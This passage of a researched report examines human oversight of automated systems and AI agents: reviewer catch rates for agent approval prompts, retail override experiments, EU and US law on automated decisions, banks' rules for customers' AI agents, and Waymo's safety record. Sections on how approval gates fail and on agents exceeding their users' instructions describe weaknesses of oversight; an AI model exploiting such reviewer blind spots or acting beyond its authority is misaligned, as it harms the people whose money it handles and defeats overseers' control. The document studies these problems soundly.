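| They decided on actions that a model escalated | 10 | 53.9% |
| They set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts didn't raise the catch rate in the experiment, but eighteen prompts probably aren't enough to tire anyone, since the lowest rates in Anthropic's study came after 50. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If a company uses a model only to choose what a person sees, that person can approve much of what the model catches. Auto mode instead blocks the action first and involves a person later.

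Writing rules in advance also helped less than one might expect. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" 81% of the time, which put off the decision. Participants explicitly approved 90% of the unrequested actions that went ahead in the rule-setting group. Yan didn't assign everyone to the groups at random, because recruitment for this group continued after the others had filled up. Some approvals were sensible. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

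*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer requests, using a model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, safety is highest when the agent escalates some actions but not all, because each extra request makes the reviewer less attentive to the rest. The best number of requests depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which the paper assumes rather than measures. Anthropic's figures suggest a limit to what fewer requests can achieve. If reviewers catch only 17% of dangerous commands when they are fresh, they would still miss about five in six however few requests they get.

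Reviewing plans seems to get people more involved, judging by the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject. A plan describes a goal, and users know more about their goals than about system commands. But calculating a catch rate from these rejections would require knowing which plans were bad. A good plan can also lead to a bad command, so plan review is better suited to catching misunderstandings than execution errors, such as a mistyped stock count or the wrong folder.

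Giving reviewers better context has the strongest experimental support, but it also leads them to reject more safe requests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in Hossain and colleagues' experiment hold. With a short description, reviewers would catch between four and five of the unsafe requests and wrongly reject about 82 safe ones. With the prompt arranged around consequences, they would catch between seven and eight and wrongly reject about 140, and they would spend almost five more hours reading. The extra catches justify this for large payments but not for stationery. In practice the rates would probably be lower, since reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request tend to stop looking for one.

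People also seem to check more closely when they have something concrete to inspect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, less often approved destructive commands or access to sensitive data. This may only be because careful people are more likely both to inspect diffs and to refuse risky actions. For the tomato order, the equivalent would be a screen that compares the stock record with the last physical count.

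A company can measure its own catch rate by planting test cases, because it knows which requests are bad. Anthropic's experiment did this, and its method would suit a purchasing department. The company would change what the buyer sees on one request, record the buyer's answer and make sure the order isn't sent. The false orders should resemble real mistakes, because a buyer who rejects an order for a million cases of tomatoes may still approve one for 328.

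A useful measurement takes many such tests. If a buyer catches 5 of 10 planted orders, the true catch rate could be from about 24% to 76%. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either way takes nearly 100 tests, or almost two years at one a week, so a company would do better to pool results from several buyers. Anthropic's study doesn't show whether planted cases also make reviewers more attentive, because each tester saw only one and the study didn't measure how carefully they checked later prompts.

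## Whether human overrides improve automated decisions

Amazon made its vendor managers justify their overrides, which makes sense if most overrides make orders worse. An override can make an order worse because it replaces the software's decision rather than just stopping it. For example, a buyer who changes an order from 220 cases to 300 may choose a worse quantity than the software did.

Ordinary business records can't show whether overrides help, because managers choose which of the software's orders to override. If they mostly step in when demand for a product is hard to predict, the overridden orders will turn out badly on average even if every change was an improvement. A few retailers have run experiments in which managers override the software as usual, but the company ignores some of the overrides at random. Apart from chance, any difference in profit between orders where the override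 was applied and orders where it was ignored is due to the overrides.

### Car parts the software wanted to drop

An American auto parts chain built software to flag underperforming products for removal from its stores. The software forecast demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The chain's buyers kept more than half of the products the software flagged.

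In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) compared the decisions of a retail chain's buyers with those of its software. For 12 months, the chain followed the buyers in some stores and the software in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

Growth-stage products, meaning those new to the market, were an exception, and overrides raised their profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The buyers lost overall because most car parts are mature or declining. If growth products earned 5% of the profit, for example, a 23% gain on them would add only about 1.2% to the total, and a loss of about 7% on everything else would produce the overall loss.

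Overrides probably helped with new products because software has little information about a part with no sales history, whereas buyers can ask suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships repair it with parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers learn which parts are wearing out before the chain sells any. The buyers told Kesavan and Kushwaha that they often discuss this with suppliers. The experiment shows only that overrides helped with new products, so this explanation rests on the interviews.

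### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, merchants could change the demand forecast before the software decided what to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profit was 4.92% higher than with automation alone.

This fits the advice of Amazon's Ralf Herbrich to fix a wrong input instead of typing in a new order. But it doesn't prove that changing inputs works better than changing decisions, because the car parts buyers could only keep products that the software would have dropped, while these merchants could raise or lower a forecast. A proper test would let the same people change both inputs and decisions.

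Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Web Appendix*, which covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products, reports that letting merchants change the software's forecasts again helped most with growth products. Forecasts that merchants could change had a mean squared error about 61% lower than the software's for growth products, but less than 1% lower for established ones. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products.

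Most of that work added little profit. The 10% of products with the highest gross margins in the previous year accounted for about two thirds of the net gain in profit. The top 30% accounted for 107% of it, because changes to some of the less valuable products reduced profit. If those estimates are right, the chain would have made slightly more profit if the merchants had skipped the other 70% of products. Skipping them would follow the same logic as ranking actions by the expected value of a review.

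The appendix also shows why a well-informed person can make forecasts worse. Let *ε* be the error in the software's forecast and *η* the change that the merchant makes. The variance of the final error is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2cov(*ε*, *η*)

If the merchant's changes are unrelated to the software's errors, the covariance is zero and the changes only add noise. For example, if the standard deviation is 20 units for the software's errors and 10 for the merchant's unrelated changes, it is about 22 for the final errors. The changes reduce the variance only if they offset the software's errors enough to bring the covariance below −var(*η*)/2. At this chain, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and the covariance, which counts twice, was −2,065, so the total fell by 1,768. Merchants with the same knowledge could have done worse than the software if they had also made many changes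 unrelated to its errors.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit. Squared error is the same whether a forecast is 10 units too high or 10 too low, but the shop in the earlier example loses more from running short than from overstocking.

### Small changes and large ones

Demand planners often change computer forecasts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. On average, planners' changes improved accuracy at three of the four. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse.

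A planner who raises a forecast from 100 to 300 has probably heard about something specific, such as a promotion, but planners are unlikely to have information precise enough to justify raising one from 100 to 105. Planners also react to a large error in the last forecast, according to Fildes and Goodwin, even though one bad week may not help predict the next.

When planners raised a forecast, they were much less likely to improve it than when they lowered it, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues see this as a bias towards optimism. For a purchasing executor, this would mean that an override to buy more deserves more suspicion than one to buy less.

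The overall benefit looks weaker in newer work. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. The average effect could still be positive if the improvements are larger than the mistakes.

A company could ignore planners' changes below a threshold such as 10%. This would save time and probably improve accuracy at first, but planners who learned about the threshold might start making bigger changes to get past it.

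### Overriding prices at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando has tested overrides on a much larger scale. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company sets prices. Each week, software predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then picks discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit. The software must stay within hard limits on prices, called guardrails, which include a maximum discount and a maximum change from one week to the next.

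Category managers, each responsible for an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the software's prices, but they can only lower them, and they set the same discount in every country. A manager who discounts a coat because it sells badly in Spain therefore also discounts it in Sweden, where it sells well, whereas the software could have discounted it only in Spain. During the period studied, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

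A pricing manager in each country then approves the overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall discount fits the country's business targets. This check can prevent Zalando from discounting too much in total, but it is very unlikely to catch a single bad price.

Zalando's first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides predicted to do worst, based on the software's forecasts of profit margins at the manager's price and at the software's price. It blocked these overrides for a random group of products without telling the category managers. The second experiment lasted 13 days, covered 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every override in the random group.

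| What Zalando blocked | Products measured | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides predicted to do badly (first experiment) | Those with such overrides | Down 60% | Up 237% |
| All overrides (second experiment) | The whole range | No clear change | No clear change |
| All overrides (second experiment) | Those with overrides | Down 38% | No clear change |
| All overrides (second experiment) | The better half of overrides, as predicted | Down 51% | Down 32% |
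| All overrides (second experiment) | The worse half of overrides, as predicted | Down 21% | No clear change |

Revenue and profit can move in opposite directions because discounts sell more units at thinner margins. Suppose a jacket costs Zalando €40. At a manager's price of €44, it sells 100 in two weeks and earns €400. At the software's price of €58, it sells 35 and earns €630, although revenue falls by more than half. But the software's price leaves 65 more jackets unsold. If Zalando later clears them at €30 each, it loses €650 on them, and the manager's price would have been better. Managers said in interviews that they often discount to clear surplus stock, and experiments of about two weeks are too short to show what happened to that stock.

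The 237% gain also sounds more dramatic than it is, because it is measured against a small base. That base is the profit these products would have made with the overrides in place, when half were profitable and half were losing money, so the profits and losses partly cancelled.

The second experiment didn't clearly repeat that gain. Blocking the worse half of its overrides, whose predicted results were similarly poor, raised profit by about 11%, but that could be due to chance. The discounts in the first experiment's overrides were about twice as deep, so managers may have been discounting more aggressively at the time.

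Blocking every override lowered profit by an estimated 3.6% across the whole product range, but the data are also consistent with a fall of 9% or a rise of 2%. The result therefore doesn't show that overrides are harmless or useless. The clearest finding is that the better half of overrides made money, since blocking them cut profit on those products by about a third.

Huelden and colleagues think this happens because managers can go beyond the guardrails. If a style suddenly goes out of fashion, the weekly limit may force the software to lower the price in steps, while a manager who follows the trend can cut it at once. The researchers suggest having the software review these cuts and allow only those that its own margin forecast supports. The evidence for keeping the better overrides is good, but the evidence for blocking the rest comes mostly from the first experiment.

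For its sales campaigns, Zalando has since moved people further from individual prices. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe software that picks the discount for each product that maximises

long-term profit + *α* × revenue during the sale

Staff choose *α*, the weight on immediate revenue, after seeing the predicted results for several values. A higher *α* means deeper discounts now and less profit later. In 23 tests across 12 markets, the new system raised profit by about 6% over the earlier mix of software, manual analysis and rules of thumb, with no loss of sales or revenue. It also updates its forecasts daily instead of weekly, so the gain can't all be credited to the change in what people decide. The result still suggests that people can keep control of a commercial goal without setting the prices themselves.

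### A stock-ordering game

In a classroom experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people did improve on the software. The 69 participants played a game based on real sales of three H&M fashion products. Each week, a standard formula, much like the order-up-to formula in the shop example, produced a suggested order. Participants worked under a different arrangement for each product, in random sequence.

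The score is the total profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. If customers want 1,000 units and each earns $4, the maximum profit is $4,000, and a score of 0.534 means a profit of $2,136. A loss counts as zero. Nobody could realistically score 1, because that would require knowing demand in advance.

| Who set the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
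| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A language model that saw the formula's advice, with guidance from a person every four weeks | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| A language model that saw the formula's advice, alone | 0.482 |
| A person who saw the advice of both the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People who set each order after reading the model's advice and reasoning earned about 10% more than the model did alone. Occasional human guidance didn't help, and average earnings were slightly lower than when the model worked alone. The researchers caution that a better way of giving guidance, or a stronger model, could change this result.

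Part of the benefit came from participants correcting for lost shipments. Some orders for one product never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on the way. If a shipment of 200 units disappears, the formula keeps the shop 200 units short of its target until someone writes the shipment off. The model did not always correct for this, and when it followed the formula, participants ordered more than it advised. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model advised, and towards autumn they ordered more.

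Average performance could rise even if nobody beat both the model and their own unaided judgment, because weak players might copy the model while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore estimated how people with the model's help performed against the better of two alternatives, the model alone or the same person without it. This stricter test showed a clear average gain for only one of the three products. Still, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, seem to have beaten both alternatives.

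The participants were classroom volunteers with no money or grades at stake, and each considered one product at a time. An Amazon vendor manager with 10,000 products couldn't give each order that much attention. The paper tested small, fast models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. People would have less to correct if a model detected every lost shipment.

### Teams of people and AI

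*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a difference of 2.3 points.

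People and AI together did better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two.

Whether overrides help depends partly on who is right when the person and the software disagree. Suppose ordering software is right on 95% of routine orders and a human buyer on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 orders, only the software is right on about 143, and only the buyer is right on about 43. A buyer who overrides every time they disagree fixes 43 orders and spoils 143. To help, the buyer has to recognise which disagreements are among the 43, and feeling sure isn't enough. For a new product, where the software might be right only 60% of the time, overriding at every disagreement would fix far more orders than it spoiled.

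The stock game's result is less surprising because people with only the formula scored nearly as well as the model. The two also made partly different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's errors.

The pattern has held for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the results, because most experiments never measured the AI on its own. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so they may have missed papers that the agents misread.

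The first comparison is encouraging for a company that wants to help its buyers. But a company deciding whether to let buyers override an executor needs the second comparison, because its alternative is to let the executor act alone.

Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it matches a suggestion from George Mason University for the car parts chain. Buyers would use what they hear from suppliers to choose which products to stock, and the software would distribute the stock across stores.

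### When people add value and when they subtract it

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyzes a mathematical model in which a manager sets an upper limit on the software's decision and the company uses the lower of the two. If the software approaches the best decision as it gets more data, and the manager's limit doesn't improve with data, the limit usually adds nothing once data are plentiful.

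They identify three exceptions. The software may lack a relevant fact, such as a competitor's price. If it recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, a station manager who can see $4.80 on the sign across the road might sensibly cap the price at $5.00. The software may also use the wrong model of demand, for example by assuming that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may be corrupt. A shopkeeper who has never sold more than 200 units in a day would reject a forecast of 1,000, even without knowing that a stray zero caused it.

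How much people add also depends on what they are overriding. Salespeople who improve on a fixed price list may not improve on good software. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion*, a study of car loans, estimates that letting local salespeople depart from head office's price list raised profit by about 11%, and that a central system based on data could have raised it by up to another 20%.

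Human overrides tend to make automated decisions worse when people follow an old habit or rely on the wrong measure. The fashion chain Zara built software to recommend prices in its clearance sales, and a 2008 pilot raised revenue by almost 6%. After the full launch in 2010, however, managers often ignored the recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, found that managers deviated more often when a product's stock would take longer to sell out. Managers had used the time to sell out as a measure before the software arrived, but their goal was to maximise revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers also deviated more when they had more prices to set and therefore less time for each.

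Zara first showed managers the revenue figure alone, which had no clear effect. When it added a reference point for comparison, the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and overall revenue also rose.

Similar habits affect ordering. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) summarises a study in which store managers put off orders that the software recommended, rushed to order when it recommended nothing, and inflated the quantities when they followed it. A manager who gets complaints about empty shelves but never sees the cost of surplus stock has good reason to order early and order extra, but not to put off recommended orders.

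Most of these experiments, like the trials of purchasing software, provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a chain earns $100 million a year without overrides, and overrides cost it 5.77% of that, or $5.77 million. The overrides would still pay for themselves if they prevented one $60 million loss every ten years. A 13-day experiment would almost certainly miss such an event, and even a year-long one probably would. A company can get this protection without letting buyers adjust every order. It can limit routine overrides to new products and cases where the buyer has specific information, and still let any buyer stop the executor when something looks badly wrong.

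## Legal duties and liability

A company that tests its staff's overrides may decide to allow fewer of them, but the law can limit that choice. The European Union will require some systems to have a person who can step in, and it already gives people rights against fully automated decisions. US law mostly lets companies decide how closely to supervise an AI system that acts alone, then holds them responsible for what it does.

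### What Article 14 requires

The human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act cover only "high-risk" systems. Some of these are parts of products that have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Others are used in fields the Act lists, including hiring, education, law enforcement and decisions about people's credit. The wholesaler's ordering software, Walmart's supplier chatbot and software that reads corporate loan agreements would normally fall outside the rules, however much money they handle. Even in the listed fields, the Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, unless they profile people.

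The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
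- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, so that it halts safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a human to approve a system's actions in advance, because having someone who watches the system and can interrupt it may be enough. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although police and border authorities can be exempt.

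The Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is much weaker than requiring them to resist it. A developer could perhaps comply with a training video and an on-screen warning. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a system could meet this requirement even if its reviewers did as badly as the testers who rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act places this duty mainly on developers, who control only some of the causes. A developer can warn a bank's loan officers about the bias, but the bank decides how much time they get for each application. Article 26 does require the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Whether "support" includes enough time is open to argument.

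### The delay to December 2027

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect less than a week before that date and postponed it, according to an article in the National Law Review. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. So in December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14 yet.

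Some systems may escape it for much longer because the Act has a grace period for those already on the market. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarifies which ones qualify. Under the original Act, the exemption lasts until the system's design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use have a 2030 deadline. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, while a nearly identical one launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the design.

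### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is the usual example.

A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The human can intervene after the decision, so this may be a form of appeal. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would make the contract exception easier to use.

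The word "solely" suggests that a company could easily avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The EU Court of Justice made this harder in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, and the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

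The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. They would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score works.

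Strictly, the ruling concerns a score that one organisation sends to another, but the same reasoning would presumably apply when a company's own employee confirms a score from its own software. EU data protection authorities had already taken a similar view in their 2018 guidelines. They wrote that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that the human role in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

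A high approval rate doesn't show whether a person or the software made the decisions. Suppose two loan officers each confirm 99% of the refusals that software recommends. One reads the file and usually agrees, while the other never opens it. Only the first officer has a good argument that a person made the decision. A bank that wants to rely on that argument should record what the officer saw, how long the review took and which cases the officer changed.

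### How an order from software binds a company

In the United States, a wholesaler is probably bound by an order for 328 cases of tomatoes even if nobody approved it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person's review. This definition covers a simple reordering formula as well as a language model. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or read the terms.

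The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents courts from refusing to enforce a contract only because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person or company that the contract would bind. Attribution will rarely be in doubt when a company has set up an executor to place orders in the company's name.

The 1999 act treats an electronic agent as a tool, despite the name. The act's official commentary explains that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, whereas an employer may have a defence when an employee exceeds their authority. If the wholesaler's $5,000 cap failed and the system placed a $50,000 order, a supplier who did not know about the cap could probably hold the wholesaler to the order.

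Under the ordinary law of mistake, a court may release the wholesaler from the contract if the supplier had reason to know that the order was a mistake. An order for 328,000 cases should make any supplier suspicious, but one for 328 probably shouldn't, so the errors that are hardest for a reviewer to spot are also the hardest to undo in court.

The 1999 act adds two narrower protections. Companies can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as confirming any order more than twice the usual size. If the supplier skips a check that would have caught the error, a wholesaler that followed the procedure may be able to cancel the order. The act also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software that offers no chance to correct it. But that second protection was written for a shopper who types 11 instead of 1, and it may not cover one whose own AI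 agent makes the mistake.

When software acts for both sides of a deal, courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault had led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. That approach works for a fixed program, but the people who deploy a language model may never have considered the particular deal it makes.

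### US guidance on bank models

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced the guidance US banks had followed since 2011 on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on models. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as testing a model before first use, comparing its output with actual outcomes and monitoring it as conditions change. Independent experts should challenge the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. If a bank urgently needs a model before testing is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

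The guidance is voluntary and states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It focuses on whether a model works overall and doesn't require a person to approve individual outputs. The much stricter market access rule requires brokers to have controls that block certain orders.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that estimates loan losses but not a payment agent built on a language model. It also excludes simple rule-based software, such as a spending cap. This leaves banks to design the controls for AI agents under their general risk management.

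In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Such a request normally only collects comments, so binding rules would take longer.

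### Outside agents in bank accounts

Banks had to decide how to handle their customers' AI agents. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can connect to users' financial accounts. A legal update in the National Law Review describes how four large US financial companies responded.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Rule for outside agents | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks them from logging in and acting | Read-only data through approved providers |
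| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents | Plans connections for information only |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Blocks logins and direct transactions | Limited read-only data |
| Wells Fargo | Terms from 24 November | Customers use them at their own risk | Agent use, unless the bank restricts it |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank wouldn't admit outside agents because "you don't want rogue agents" (Hong, 2026). The security concern is real because an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. The bank may therefore be unable to distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's.

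Banks also have a commercial reason to keep such agents out. Checking accounts pay roughly 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% or more. An agent that moved $10,000 from checking to one of these alternatives would earn the customer about $320 more a year and deprive the bank of cheap funding. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan is itself testing Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts customers' cash flow and moves their money to earn more. The bank evidently objects more to agents it doesn't control than to automated transfers themselves.

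Chase's new terms determine who pays if an agent gets past a block. According to the National Law Review's update, from 1 January 2027 a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and Chase may treat its instructions as the customer's own. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, published by More, cites Moneywise and gives 27 October as the date the new agreement took effect. The agreement also forbids outside services from logging in with customers' passwords.

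Citigroup added similar terms in November. More reports that the terms cover cases where an agent misunderstands the customer or exceeds its authority, and that Citi doesn't have to investigate whether an action contradicted the customer's instructions. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools.

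Wells Fargo has extended to AI agents a rule it already had for people. Under its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, customers are responsible for transactions by anyone they authorise to use an account, including ones the customer "did not want or intend". The bank lets customers restrict some of those people, for example to only viewing balances, but these limits don't apply to an AI agent that has the customer's password. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) words the new rule cautiously, saying the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's and may block some agents.

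A contract can't remove the rights that the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives consumers. The Act can limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they report it quickly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave their password to the person who made the transfer, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

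An AI agent that should pay a $200 electricity bill might send $2,000 to the wrong company. If courts treat the agent, or the company running it, like a person with the customer's password, the customer bears the loss unless someone returns the money. If courts don't, the bank might have to refund it. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such questions to reach the courts. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only consumers, so a company whose payment agent makes the same mistake has to rely on its contract and commercial law.

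Better records would help resolve these disputes. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Meta is developing a standard called Poppy, under which an agent would identify itself and get the customer's permission. The German bank Scalable Capital lets outside assistants propose trades but requires customers to approve them, and it doesn't allow the assistants to make payments or withdraw money.

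Target now treats purchases by AI agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

### The dispute over mandatory approval

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green thinks these policies can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable without fixing it. For example, an agency might answer complaints about inaccurate fraud scores by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the official follows nearly every score, the errors continue, and the official may get the blame for them.

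Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the system goes into use. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, similarly complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

The evidence on catch rates supports the first half of Green's argument. The second half is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems an agency would have abandoned if it couldn't promise human review. The second half also applies less to an executor that can lose only its owner's money, because the owner has a reason to find out whether the approval gate works.

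Catching errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies three: people may correct errors and bias, they can be held accountable when software can't be, and they can consider someone's individual circumstances. Someone wrongly refused a loan needs a person who can listen, explain the decision and reverse it, even if that person catches few errors beforehand.

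Accountability is a weaker argument for having someone approve every action. The law can already hold a company responsible for its software's orders without naming an employee, and blaming a clerk who had 12 seconds for each order would do little to improve later ones. The market access rule instead requires a broker's chief executive to certify the firm's controls each year. A chief executive can pay for better software, more reviewers or an automatic stop, while the clerk can usually only accept or reject what appears on the screen.

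## Safety records and failures in deployment

Contracts and statutes determine who pays for an executor's mistakes, but few companies publish how often those mistakes happen. One of the best records comes from driverless taxis, whose operators must report crashes to the US government.

### What Waymo's 82% measures

Waymo runs taxis that steer and brake without anyone approving each manoeuvre, but only on mapped roads in particular cities. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

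The comparison is between Waymo's injury crashes per mile and those of people driving in the same places. If those drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 194. In June, Waymo used a similar method to estimate that it had avoided 707 injury crashes since it began operating.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Its engineers also wrote an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, although InsideEVs notes that it passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers, has since done its own comparison. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes, so the 82% figure is believable.

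Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. The overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars drive, and Waymo could probably improve it without changing the software by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix.

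The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and teenage drivers, so a sober professional would be a tougher comparison. The data are too limited for a precise comparison of deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three in 270 million miles.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its software repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose taxi sped up in a work zone while police chased it. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, recalled 3,800 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

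Despite the fixes, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

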